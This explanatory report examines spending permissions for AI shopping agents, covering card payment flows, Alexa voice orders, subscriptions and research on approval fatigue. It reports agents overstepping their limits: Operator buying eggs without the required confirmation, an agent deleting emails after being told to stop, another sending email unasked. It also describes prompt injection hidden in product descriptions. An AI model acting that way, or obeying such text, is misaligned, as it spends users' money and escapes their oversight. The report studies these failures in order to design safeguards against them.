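# Standing spending authority for AI agents and how it fails

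## What standing spending authority is and how an agent's payment works

Standing spending authority is permission, given once, for software to make purchases without approval of each one. A person grants it by setting what the software may buy, how much it may spend, and perhaps which shops it may use and when the permission ends. The software then decides when to buy and which product to pick. AI agents have made this a practical matter for ordinary shoppers. *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes these agents as programmes that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, such as finding products, comparing prices and completing a purchase, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. A shopping agent is an AI agent that can both fill a basket and start the payment.

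Under standing spending authority, the user agrees only to bounds, and nobody knows the product, price or day until the software chooses them. More familiar arrangements require more specific approval. A shopper who approves a basket authorizes only that purchase. A saved card spares the shopper the typing, but somebody still has to place each order. A fixed subscription is the closest arrangement, since charges recur without fresh approval. But the subscriber has agreed beforehand to the item, price and schedule, so anyone can compare a charge with a known figure, which standing spending authority doesn't provide.

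A household might let its shopping agent reorder detergent and coffee, spending at most $60 an order and $150 a month. After two $60 orders, only $30 is left for the month, so a third order of that size has to wait. If the monthly limit is reliably enforced, the agent can spend no more than $150 in a month or $1,800 in a year, but the limit doesn't ensure that it buys the right detergent. The permission also has gaps that the household probably didn't notice when granting it. It doesn't specify a brand, size or shop, whether the delivery charge counts towards the $60, or whether "coffee" includes a $55 bag of rare beans. A neighbour given the same instruction would settle most of these questions by common sense. The agent has to settle them too, and the household sees what it decided only after the money is spent.

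### One card payment, step by step

Suppose first that a member of the household buys $42 of shopping on a supermarket's website. The shopper checks the items and the total, enters a card number, expiry date and security code, and presses "buy". The merchant's website runs its own fraud checks and sends a payment request to its payment processor, a company that handles card payments for merchants. The processor passes the request to the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, which carries messages between the merchant's side and the cardholder's side and sets the rules for both. The network uses the first digits of the card number to identify the issuer, the bank or company that provided the card, and forwards the request to it.

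The issuer makes the main decision. It checks that the card is active, that the security code matches and that the account has enough credit or money, and it compares the charge with the account's history. It may also ask the cardholder to confirm in a banking app or with a one-time code. Its answer travels back along the same route, usually within seconds. An approval reserves the $42. The merchant claims the money later, often when the goods ship, and the banks settle with each other over the following days. American Express is often both the network and the issuer.

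| Party | What it normally sees | How it can stop the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| User | Items, total, delivery terms, chosen card | Abandons the basket or fails to confirm |
| Merchant | Items, total, address, the device and its behaviour on the site | Refuses the order |
| Payment processor | Amount, merchant, card details, some fraud signals | Rejects a request under its fraud rules |
| Card network | Amount, merchant, type of business, card details | Rejects a request that breaks its rules |
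| Issuer | The network's information, plus the account's balance and history | Declines the charge |

The issuer therefore has the most control over the money but knows very little about the goods. An ordinary request includes the merchant's name, a code for its line of business and the amount, but doesn't list the items. With that information, an issuer could enforce the household's $60 limit but couldn't tell whether the agent was buying detergent or gin.

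If something goes wrong later, the cardholder can open a dispute, asking the issuer to reverse the charge. Banks call this reversal a chargeback. Typical grounds are that the goods never arrived, that they arrived broken, or that the payment was unauthorised, meaning the account holder did not permit it under the applicable law's definition of permission. The merchant can contest the claim with evidence such as a delivery record.

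### The same payment with an agent at the checkout

A shopping agent works in a loop. Its language model receives the user's instructions and the text of a web page, picks an action (search, add to basket, submit), receives the result, and picks again. Some agents operate a shop's website through a browser, much as a person would. Others send a structured order to an interface the merchant has built for agents. OpenAI's first buy button in ChatGPT used such an interface. VentureBeat reported that ChatGPT sent the order details to the merchant's system, and that the merchant remained the seller of record, responsible for delivery, returns and support.

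After the merchant, the payment's route hardly changes. Under a partnership that Visa and OpenAI announced in June 2026, OpenAI would supply the technology agents use to make decisions and start purchases, and Visa would provide payment authorisation and fraud monitoring, according to Ortutay and Sweet (2026) in *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop*. Visa also continues to handle chargebacks and refunds, Axios reported in *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026).

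The merchant often receives a payment token instead of the card number, and the card network can match the token to the real card. A token can be restricted to one agent, one merchant or one amount, so a thief who copies it gains much less than from a card number. The user can also cancel the token without replacing the card.

When an agent pays, the checks along the way no longer mean the same thing. Google notes in its documentation for the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents, that existing payment systems assume a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. Several safeguards depend on that assumption, and they weaken in different ways.

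When an agent pays, the most obvious loss is the shopper's final check of the basket. No one else can make this check, because the merchant does not know what the household wanted and the issuer does not know what is in the basket. The card's security code also becomes less useful. It counts as evidence that the buyer has the card at hand, but software with stored card details can supply it whether or not the user wants the purchase. A one-time code remains useful only while it reaches a person. If the agent can read the household's messages, the code confirms little more than that the agent is running.

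Merchants have a different problem, because their fraud tools have long treated automated behaviour as a warning sign, and now a good customer may be a piece of software. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI tells businesses that their websites must avoid blocking agents by accident and that their payment and risk systems must recognise legitimate purchases by agents. A merchant that loosens its screening to let agents in needs another way to keep out fraudulent ones. The issuer also finds it harder to judge a purchase by comparing it with past spending, since an agent might buy coffee at four in the morning from an unfamiliar shop because the price was lowest, which can look like theft.

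Checks on the payment itself still work fully, unlike the weakened checks, which were all in some way checks on the person. Software can establish that a card is active, that the account has money in it and that $42 is less than $60, no matter who is shopping.

The agent is also vulnerable to prompt injection, a weakness that human shoppers do not have in the same form. Prompt injection is text placed where an AI system will read it so that the system treats it as an instruction. A dishonest coffee seller might hide an instruction to order six bags in a product description, and the agent may comply because the household's request and the seller's page both reach it as text. Sood (2026) reported in *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* that Google's agent has protections that reduce this risk, which is a weaker claim than preventing it. If the six bags cost $58, the payment would look normal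 to the network and the issuer.

### Four questions about any purchase

When an agent makes a doubtful payment, it helps to split the usual question of whether it was authorised into four separate questions, because "authorised" can mean several things.

Whether the agent may pay depends on the permission and its limits. The household's agent may not place an order for $61, even if the coffee is exactly right and good value.

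The purchase must also match what the household asked for. If the household asked for "detergent" and meant laundry liquid, a $20 order of dishwasher tablets fails this test, even though it is well within both limits.

An agent can have permission to buy something, follow the user's instruction, and still make a poor choice for the user. Suppose it buys the right laundry liquid for $30 when another shop the household uses sells the same bottle for $18. The household is $12 worse off and may never find out.

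Can the purchase be undone? A sealed bottle can usually be returned, but an opened bag of coffee probably can't. How much the other three questions matter often depends on this one, since a mistake that costs nothing to reverse is mainly a nuisance.

*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) gives a larger-scale example. A user asks an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that removes the checked bags. Every payment was authorised, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. By booking the wrong weekend, the agent failed to buy what the user asked for, and the user loses money on that error because the fare is nonrefundable. The hotel is more likely a poor choice, unless the user had mentioned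 the beach. Wagman concludes that "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge", and that present systems can verify only the authorisation to spend.

Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, told Ortutay and Sweet that Visa will judge disputes over agents' purchases by its usual tests of whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He acknowledged that in some cases both may have done their part and "something happened in the middle". Visa's response is to change its tokens and capture more data about each transaction. That data should help establish what the user permitted and what the agent ordered, as should signed mandates, the digital records of permission that AP2 relies on. But neither would probably show that the $30 bottle was a bad buy. Even a complete record of an error doesn't settle who pays for it, and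 Wagman argues that no existing rule clearly does.

### Where things stand in December 2026

Several of the largest technology and payment companies now support payments by AI agents. Google added card payments through Visa and Mastercard tokens to Gemini's task mode for US users, as Rijo (2026) reported on 17 November in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*. Less than a week later, Visa released a new version of Visa CLI, its wallet for AI agents, according to *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) by the payments news site PYMNTS.

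Some of the best-known products that let an agent pay do not give it standing spending authority. Claude Duet, the agent that Anthropic released as a preview in October, makes online purchases with the user's approval. In June, Forestell illustrated the partnership with OpenAI by describing a customer who asks for wireless headphones under $150 and leaves ChatGPT to find and buy a pair. But OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched on 13 November for US subscribers to its Pro plan, requires the user to approve each payment with a security check, such as a fingerprint scan.

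Walmart's plan comes closer to what the household wants. On 21 October the company said it would launch Agent Profiles within a month. Customers would add each AI assistant to their Walmart account as a separate profile, then either approve every purchase or let the agent buy on its own up to a limit they set, such as $50, $100 or $200. They could delete a profile at any time. The Straits Times reported that Walmart compared this to adding an authorised user to a credit card. The comparison fits the payment well enough, but an authorised user is usually a person the cardholder knows, whereas an agent might buy six bags of coffee because a product description contained an instruction to do so.

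Companies say that wider delegation will follow. In a statement quoted by Steele (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, OpenAI says it expects users eventually to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within spending limits, purchase categories or time periods. Visa expects most transactions to involve a notification and human approval at first. Forestell then asked listeners to imagine that, after they had approved a thousand purchases, the agent offered to stop checking. Wagman goes further and argues that an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only a faster checkout button, so the requirement will not and should not last.

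These are forecasts, and two of them come from companies that stand to gain if they come true. In Forestell's scenario, the thousand approvals are good evidence about an agent only if the user looked at what it was buying, and someone who has approved nine hundred orders of detergent and coffee may well have stopped looking.

Merchants can also block or restrict agents. Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, in September and has moved to restrict agents from Google and OpenAI, while promoting its own shopping tools. United Airlines announced limits on agents' access to its digital platforms in November, Steele reported. So even with a valid permission and a working payment token, the household's agent may be unable to order from the shop with the cheapest detergent.

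## Confirming that an order was meant: voice assistants and AI agents

In early January 2017, American news outlets reported that a six-year-old girl in Dallas had bought a dollhouse by asking her family's Amazon Echo, a speaker that runs the voice assistant Alexa, "Can you play dollhouse with me and get me a dollhouse?" According to The Verge's *Amazon's Alexa started ordering people dollhouses after hearing its name on TV* (2017), the device ordered a KidKraft Sparkle mansion, which other outlets priced at $170, and four pounds of sugar cookies. When the San Diego television station CW6 covered the story on its morning show, the presenter Jim Patton said how much he liked the girl's "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse". Viewers then complained that their own Echos had heard him and tried to order dollhouses too.

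CW6 had reported only that Echos in San Diego tried to order dollhouses. Fox News' *TV news report prompts viewers' Amazon Echo devices to order unwanted dollhouses* (2017) also described attempts, but some later accounts said the devices had bought the toy. Patton told The Verge that he didn't think any of the orders went through. He had seen one other email and had heard of more, along with calls to the news desk. A month later the fact-checking site Snopes looked for viewers who had received a dollhouse and found none, and a source told the trade magazine Adweek that orders had not surged after the broadcast. Patton's remark probably activated some Echos, and a few may have begun an order, but there is no good evidence that any viewer paid for a dollhouse.

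The girl's own order is harder to judge. Amazon says that a shopper has to ask Alexa to order a product and then answer "yes" when it asks for confirmation. So, as Adweek pointed out, she would have had to make four mistakes, two for the dollhouse and two for the cookies. Her mother showed an interviewer the device's log, where Alexa appears to have answered the girl's question with "Sorry, I couldn't find the answer to your question." Snopes tried the same words and several variations on two devices, and Alexa never asked it to confirm an order. Only the word "order" seemed to start a purchase, and Alexa always handled two items separately.

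Yet a dollhouse does seem to have arrived, since the parents reportedly gave it to a children's hospital. They also reportedly set up a code for future purchases. A later exchange with the device could explain the order, but none of these accounts includes one. If Snopes was right about the word "order", Patton's remark was closer to a working command than the girl's question was.

### Where a voice order can go wrong

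A voice assistant starts recording when it detects its wake word, here "Alexa". Speech recognition turns the recording into text, and other software interprets the request. The assistant may check who is speaking. It then picks a product, gives the price and asks for confirmation. After the order, the buyer may still be able to cancel or return the goods.

| Step | The Dallas order | The San Diego broadcast |
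|---|---|---|
| Wake word | Worked, since the girl was talking to the device | Failed, since a television set off the device |
| Understanding the request | Doubtful: a child's question apparently became an order | Failed wherever a device took a remark for an order |
| Identifying the speaker | No check | No check |
| Choosing the product | A $170 dollhouse, though she had named no model or price | No known purchase |
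| Confirmation | Failed, if Amazon's account of the process is right | Apparently worked |
| Cancellation or return | Available, but the family gave the dollhouse away | Not needed |

Requiring a spoken "yes" seems to have prevented unintended orders in San Diego. A broadcast can contain something that sounds like an order, but it's unlikely to contain a "yes" a few seconds later, when the device is waiting for one. The requirement does little to stop a child who wants the dollhouse and will say "yes" when asked.

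That requires the device to know who is talking, and in January 2017 Alexa couldn't tell whether a speaker was an authorised user, according to Gizmodo's *TV Report on Accidental Amazon Orders Triggers Attempted Amazon Orders*. Owners could instead set a spoken code, which Quartz described as four digits long. A code stops orders from a television, and from a small child who hasn't overheard it. Voice recognition would have stopped both too, but it only establishes who spoke, so it would still accept an order when a parent was just reading the girl's question aloud to a friend.

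Gizmodo mentions another purchase that shows this weakness, though it didn't involve a voice assistant. In December 2016, a six-year-old pressed her sleeping mother's thumb to a smartphone and confirmed an order for $250 of Pokémon toys. The fingerprint matched, but the phone couldn't detect that the mother was asleep. Any fingerprint check has this gap, including one that protects an AI agent's wallet.

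Amazon had also switched voice purchasing on by default, so a household could own a device that was able to spend money without anyone having decided that it should. One television programme could reach such devices across a whole city. Turning the feature off removes the risk but also the convenience. Amazon's free returns covered mistaken orders, but only for physical products and only if somebody noticed the mistake. A family that would notice an unexpected dollhouse may well not notice that its coffee is a slightly more expensive blend than last month's.

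### An agent that did not ask

A shopping agent usually works from typed instructions inside accounts the user has already logged into, so mishearing and mistaken identity matter less. Most of the difficulty is in understanding the request and getting confirmation.

In February 2025 the journalist Geoffrey Fowler tested Operator, an early OpenAI agent that worked through its own web browser. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), he describes asking it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services, which also gave it access to the credit cards he had saved there, though he didn't think about that at the time. It found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, so it moved on to Instacart. Fowler left his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app notified him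 of a purchase.

The eggs cost $13.19. Operator added a $3 tip and a $3 priority fee, and with delivery, service and bag charges the total came to $31.43. Fowler had asked only for a search, so he had not authorized a purchase at any price. OpenAI's rules required Operator to get the user's confirmation before buying anything. The company told him that Operator had made a mistake and that it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that his case wasn't the only one.

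Alexa's "yes" and Operator's confirmation look alike to a shopper but work differently. Amazon described the "yes" as a step in the ordering process without which no order could go through. Operator's model apparently had to recognise for itself that the next click would spend money, and then stop. One of the fixes OpenAI promised was better detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should ask the user. This safeguard is weakest when the user most needs it, because a model that has misunderstood the task may also not recognise that it should ask.

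*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a similar failure outside shopping. A safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox without confirmation and continued after she told it to stop. Yan concludes that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily enforced. An approval step is much harder to bypass if separate software, such as the wallet that holds the card, blocks payment until the user has agreed.

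Even asking Fowler to confirm the order before placing it might not have protected him. Operator later reported the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees. If it had asked him to approve that figure, he would have agreed to a price $11.75 lower than the one he paid.

In November 2026, an unwanted order went through even though a person completed the purchase. Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* that Matt Smith, of the equity firm Rebellionaire, received 72 eggs he hadn't asked for. Smith had given his agent a photo of a shopping list. The agent added four cartons of 18 eggs to the basket, and by its account Smith then checked out himself. When he asked why, the agent said it might have misread the line for eggs. Smith replied that the list had no such line, and the agent admitted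 that it had added the eggs for no reason.

The evidence for this is a screenshot Smith posted of the agent explaining its own earlier behaviour, and such explanations aren't very reliable. But if the agent's account of the checkout is right, Smith had a chance to notice the four large cartons of eggs and didn't.

Agents also still act without asking. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674*, Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of Moxxie Ventures, reported that an AI personal assistant called Instinct had sent an email from her account without checking with her. The email was harmless, but she disconnected Instinct from the account. Its operator later said it had made changes to prevent some actions.

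### How much people want to hand over

An agent that asked before everything would avoid Fowler's problem, and many people say they want this, at least for payments. *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey by the consultancy Accenture of 25,590 consumers in 16 countries, carried out in January 2026. Of these, 74% would instruct an agent to carry out particular tasks, and 32% would let it choose a product within a budget and then approve the payment themselves. Only 9% would let it complete purchases on its own.

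Later accounts tend to shorten the first figure to a claim such as "74% would delegate routine shopping". The original figure covers tasks such as negotiating a deal, resolving a complaint, renewing a subscription or reordering, with the agent acting strictly on instructions. Many respondents may therefore have been thinking of tasks like returning a pair of shoes rather than shopping.

Few people will give up the final say over a purchase just because it is dull. One interviewee in Hong Kong told Accenture that an agent could handle goods like detergent because buying them is "routine and boring", but only 8.6% of respondents were open to autonomous buying for routine replenishment, the category that includes groceries and homecare. The figure was 12.5% for insurance, telecoms and utilities.

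These figures depend a good deal on the question. In a survey by the marketing firm RTB House, reported by Retail Dive, 42% of American millennials would let an agent buy things within a $250 budget if they could return the purchases within seven days. Without the right to return, the share fell to about a third. That is still far above Accenture's 9%, but RTB House asked younger Americans about a stated budget, whereas Accenture's figure covers all ages in 16 countries. The research firm Forrester came closer to Accenture's result in *Consumers Aren't Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*. It found that most consumers who accept some autonomy stop short of payment, and that the few exceptions mainly involve routine or cheap purchases, or strict preset rules.

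### Where people draw the line on a particular purchase

In *Preference Is Not Permission* (October 2026), Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan of ZOZO Research in Tokyo studied which purchases people would want to check. A general question about agents can't show this. The researchers wanted to separate whether a product suits the user from whether the agent may buy it without asking, which tests of shopping agents often treat as one question.

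The researchers built 15 shopping situations from real reviews, ten for fashion and five for hotels. Each shopper had a particular worry, such as whether a garment would fit. In the most favourable version, the product matched the shopper's taste and the available information settled the worry. The price was normal, the shopper could return the item or cancel the booking, and there was no rush. The other versions changed one or two of these conditions at a time, for example by making the sale final or removing the information about fit. Each situation had 18 versions, for a total of 270 cases.

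Fifteen annotators put themselves in the shopper's place and chose the furthest step they would let the agent take without consulting them: "don't buy", "confirm first" or "buy automatically". One annotator judged all 270 cases and the others judged 60 each. Even in the most favourable version, the annotators withheld automatic buying in 37 of the 63 judgements, choosing "confirm first" in 33 of those 37. They allowed automatic buying in 50% of judgements about hotels and 25% of those about clothes. Agreement between annotators was low, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

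The researchers gave the same cases to 16 language models, with standing instructions that ranged from buying only when certain to simply buying the best match. To score the models, they ranked the three choices from lowest to highest as refusing, confirming and buying. Overreach is the average of max(0, *a* − *h*), where *a* is the rank of the model's choice and *h* is the rank of the annotator's. A model that buys scores 1 if the annotator wanted to confirm first and 2 if the annotator would have refused. Overcaution is the same calculation with *a* and *h* swapped.

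Under the two most cautious instructions, the models' overreach ranged from 0.04 to 0.53. Under the most permissive instruction, it exceeded 0.85 for four models, including GPT-5-mini and Llama-4-Scout. The models with the lowest overreach often held back from buying when the annotators would have allowed it.

Price had little effect on the models' decisions until it exceeded the user's stated limit. Under the neutral and permissive instructions, they went ahead in 91% to 99% of cases when the price was 12% to 90% of the limit, and almost never when it was 20% over. An agent like this would respect the household's $60 limit but would treat a $54 bag of coffee much like a $10 one. The wording of the instruction mattered more when a purchase was irreversible. The models declined to commit to 92% of the final-sale fashion items under the most cautious wording, but only 17% under the most permissive.

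Of the purchases that models made when product information was missing or conflicting, 60% came after the model had labelled the information that way. Reading product pages more accurately wouldn't prevent these purchases, because the model had already identified the problem.

Shimizu and colleagues therefore tried a separate check, in which a second, cheaper model assessed only whether the product information settled the shopper's worry. If it didn't, the agent had to ask before buying. This stopped every purchase made on weak information. Under the most permissive instruction, it produced 181 requests for confirmation, while always confirming would have produced 657. But the researchers had created the information gaps themselves, so they were easy to find. Pages on real shopping sites are messier, and the check covers only this one reason for asking the shopper to confirm.

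The annotators disagreed so much that one rule wouldn't suit everybody. After learning from 30 to 40 of one annotator's judgements, a simple statistical model correctly predicted whether that person would allow automatic purchase in a median of 79% of new cases. What it learned about clothes was of little use for hotels. When the researchers gave the language models a short written summary of each annotator's preferences, all 16 made fewer purchases that the annotator wouldn't have allowed. The share of cases in which Gemini-3.1-Pro bought without permission fell from 42% to 11%. For the weakest model, Qwen3-Next-80B, it fell from 87% to 48%.

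The annotators were role-playing with no money at stake, and none of the 16 models is among the newest as of December 2026, so the exact error rates probably won't carry over to current agents. The annotators' reluctance is better supported, since it agrees with Accenture's much larger survey.

### Approving without reading

The argument for approving every purchase is that only the user can check a basket against what they wanted, and Operator shows what can happen without that check. Wagman objects that an agent that always needs approval is only a faster checkout button. Another objection is that people who approve requests all day may stop reading them.

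The best numbers on this come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show whether users would catch a dangerous one. To test this, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers, and partway through each session the vendor replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% once testers had seen 50 or more requests.

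Anthropic published these results while replacing manual approval with an automatic checker as the default, so it had a reason to make manual approval look bad. The testers also worked in a test environment where carelessness had no consequences for them. But neither fact easily explains the decline over a session, which also fits other evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, users had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the request for approval showed a technical command without making its effect clear.

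People do read some requests. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Plans appear less often than commands, are easier to understand, and contain more to disagree with.

Yan's experiment is closer to shopping. In it, 113 US residents who didn't work in software each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the participant's assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond them, such as adding $12 travel insurance or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve every action. For the second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information.

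| | Approve every action | AI model screens actions | User sets rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for approval | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The people who set their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 about money, which postponed most of the decisions. When asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions, including the travel insurance in 19 of 31 cases. Requiring approval for each action worked better, but 12 of the 34 people in that group still accepted the unrequested insurance.

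Fatigue can't fully explain this, because the group that set its own rules saw fewer requests than the group that approved everything. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel that they had dealt with the risk. Another possible explanation is that people who chose "never" for a category saw no requests in it, so those who did see requests were readier to say yes. Some participants may also have wanted the insurance. Yan counts any action beyond the assigned task as overreach, even if the participant liked the idea. The shortfall against the group with AI screening was also not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that an "ask" rule protects people much by itself, but it doesn't establish why they say yes.

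### When the household's agent should ask

The household makes far fewer decisions than a programmer does. If its orders average $40, the $150 monthly limit allows three, which is too few requests to tire anyone. The complaint that approval defeats delegation is therefore weaker for this household. But the coffee may run out while a request sits unanswered, and the user may start approving the requests by reflex because they look so alike. If the same person also lets agents handle groceries, travel and bills, the high volume of requests will return.

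It would make sense to let the agent reorder the same product from the same shop at roughly the usual price, and to require approval for changes such as a new brand or size, an unfamiliar seller, a final sale or a sharp rise in price. The agent should also ask when the product page leaves it unclear whether the tablets are for clothes or dishes. Shimizu and colleagues varied most of these conditions, and their annotators became more cautious as the conditions worsened. Under these rules, a request would usually contain something new to the user, which is a reason to read it. It should show the item, the seller, the return terms and the full charge including delivery. The charge should come from the shop's checkout, since Operator's own figure was wrong.

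The agent could also learn the household's preferences from its answers, but at three orders a month, collecting 30 to 40 judgements would take about a year. The household would do better to judge a set of made-up examples at the start. Everyday approvals are also unreliable evidence of what the household wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. The same doubt applies to the thousand approvals that Forestell imagined. Anthropic's experiment suggests a way to test whether the user is still reading the requests. The agent could occasionally present an obviously wrong order that cannot go through, and see whether the user refuses it.

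A refusal can also be ambiguous. With Alexa, "no" ended the order, but an agent that can't buy a $55 bag of rare beans may look for another way to complete its task. It could choose a $50 bag from a different shop, which would still be coffee and under the limit. The household may have objected to the seller, the price or buying rare beans at all, and the agent has to guess which unless the approval step lets the household specify.

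## Setting up automatic reordering and price-triggered buying

Something has to start an order before an agent can ask for approval. Retailers have offered automatic reordering for years, and their services start an order on a set date, when stock seems low, or when the price falls far enough. Each trigger is incomplete on its own. For example, a set date doesn't reflect how much detergent the household has used, and a price alert may go off when the cupboard is already full.

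### Buying by the calendar

With Amazon's Subscribe & Save, the customer picks a product and a delivery interval, then receives deliveries, often at a discount, until they cancel. Amazon says the program has tens of millions of subscribers.

The service leaves the price open, although it looks like a fixed subscription. Under Amazon's *Subscribe & Save Terms & Conditions*, last updated in January 2024, the customer pays the item's price on the day Amazon processes each order, less the discount and plus any tax, shipping and fees. Amazon may change the price "at any time for any reason", and the discount and the seller can change too. If the item is unavailable, Amazon may send a backup product, but only one the customer has already selected. The customer has therefore granted something close to standing spending authority, choosing the products but setting no maximum price.

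The customer's main protection is the reminder email Amazon sends before each delivery, which includes the price. Amazon promises on its help page *Subscribe & Save* never to charge more than that price. If the customer does nothing, the purchase goes ahead. The customer can instead skip the delivery or cancel the subscription online, or, as of October 2026, ask Amazon's AI assistant to skip the delivery. *Cancel Your Subscribe & Save Subscription* explains that a cancellation applies to the coming delivery only if made before a cut-off date.

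Cancelling a card may not stop the orders. If the original payment method fails, the terms allow Amazon to charge another one saved in the account, so a household that had put its $150 monthly limit on one card might have its coffee charged to another. Customers can't pay for these subscriptions with benefit cards from SNAP, the US food assistance programme, because the cards require a PIN before each purchase.

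### A coffee subscription that rose by 73%

In May 2026 Aaron and Leah Herman, a couple from Pittsburgh, sued Amazon over a subscription to Lavazza espresso coffee. Stritmatter Law's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which the couple's lawyers filed in federal court in Washington State, lists these orders:

| Date in 2024 | Price before discount | Price after 15% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February | $19.53 | $16.60 |
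| 11 April | $20.05 | $17.04 |
| 26 July | $25.00 | $21.25 |
| 20 October | $33.75 | $28.69 |

The Hermans received their 15% discount every time and still ended up paying 73% more. They allege that Amazon attracts subscribers with a low first price and then raises it, and that existing subscribers often pay more than new ones would to the same seller. If so, a customer could save money by cancelling and signing up again. The figures alone don't prove a deliberate strategy, since coffee prices were rising worldwide in 2024.

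According to Shopifreaks (2026), Amazon replied that subscribers get emails showing price changes before each order and can change, skip or cancel it. The Hermans got such an email before the October order, but they say it arrived at 8:54 p.m. on the last day for making changes, which left them about three hours to compare prices and act.

The household's $60 limit wouldn't have stopped any of these orders. A rule requiring approval when the price is more than 15% above the last order would have caught the increases in July (25%) and October (35%). But six successive increases of 10% would raise the price by 77% without triggering the rule. The agent should therefore compare each price with the last one that a person approved.

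### Twelve packs delivered, nine used

A schedule can waste money even if the price never changes. Suppose the household uses a pack of detergent every 40 days but receives one every 30. In 360 days it receives 12 packs and uses 9. At $20 a pack, it spends $60 a year on detergent it doesn't use, though no single order comes near either spending limit.

If a pack lasted only 25 days, the household would run out and notice the mistake. A surplus grows by just one pack every 120 days, so people are more likely to leave it uncorrected. The seller also has little reason to point it out.

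The household could change the interval to 40 days or, if the shop offers only monthly deliveries, skip every fourth one. Somebody would then have to remember to skip a delivery three times a year.

A shopping agent could estimate the right interval instead, but not from past orders alone. Those would show one pack every 30 days, and the agent might conclude that the household uses packs at that rate. Its own excess orders would then support the mistaken estimate. The agent needs information from outside the order history, such as a message from the household when somebody opens the last pack.

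### Letting a device reorder

Amazon Dash Replenishment gets that information from the appliance. The customer connects a device to Alexa and turns on "smart reordering" in the Alexa app. According to Amazon's guidance for device makers, the device then reports how much is left as the customer uses supplies, and Alexa either notifies the customer or places an order. Amazon's list of suitable devices includes printers, which need ink, and washing machines, which need detergent.

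The customer has agreed to buy more of a product whenever the device reports that supplies are low, without knowing when that will be. The report may be an estimate. For example, a washing machine that counts washes could overstate how much detergent a family has used if the family mostly runs small loads, and it wouldn't account for a bottle someone bought at the supermarket.

Amazon advises device makers to set up alerts that warn them if a device doesn't report within the expected period, so that they can fix the problem before it affects reordering. These alerts would catch a device that has stopped reporting, but not one that keeps wrongly reporting an empty detergent tank. If such a device ordered a $20 pack every day, the household's $150 monthly limit would stop it only after seven packs. A rule allowing one pack every 30 days would stop it after the first.

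Device makers can also profit from reordering, either by selling their own supplies through the service or by taking a share of the revenue from other brands. This gives customers a reason to check whether reorders are placed too early, though it isn't evidence that any maker does this.

Printer makers' ink plans often separate the order from the charge. The customer pays a monthly fee for a set number of pages, and a low-ink report only prompts the company to send a cartridge. If a faulty sensor reports low ink, the company sends an unneeded cartridge but the customer isn't directly charged for it. The customer still pays the fee in months when nobody prints much.

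### Buying when the price falls

Amazon's AI shopping assistant, renamed from Rufus to Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, can buy a product once it reaches a target price. One of Amazon's example requests is "Purchase this t-shirt when it's $15 or less". The assistant checks the price regularly and pays with the customer's default payment method. When the feature was still part of Rufus, Amazon offered it to Prime members. It said customers would receive a notification after the order and could cancel for free within 24 hours. A request lasted six months unless the customer withdrew it earlier. Amazon was still promoting automatic buying in November 2026.

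The customer sets a maximum price, which Subscribe & Save doesn't allow. A request expires after six months, but that is long enough for the customer to forget it and buy the same headphones elsewhere. The customer has 24 hours to cancel, which helps only if they see the notification in time.

A percentage target is also riskier than a fixed price. If headphones normally cost $100, a customer who asks for 30% off probably expects to pay $70. If the shop first raises the price to $140 and measures the discount from that price, the same instruction allows a purchase at $98.

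Amazon handles staples such as detergent differently. Its Scheduled Actions can find products and put them in the basket every month, but the customer has to review the basket and check out. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) describes both features. Under this cautious split, the assistant can pay automatically for a product the customer has named, or choose a product itself and leave the payment to the customer. The review is useful because, as Techlicious notes, the assistant's recommendations include sponsored products.

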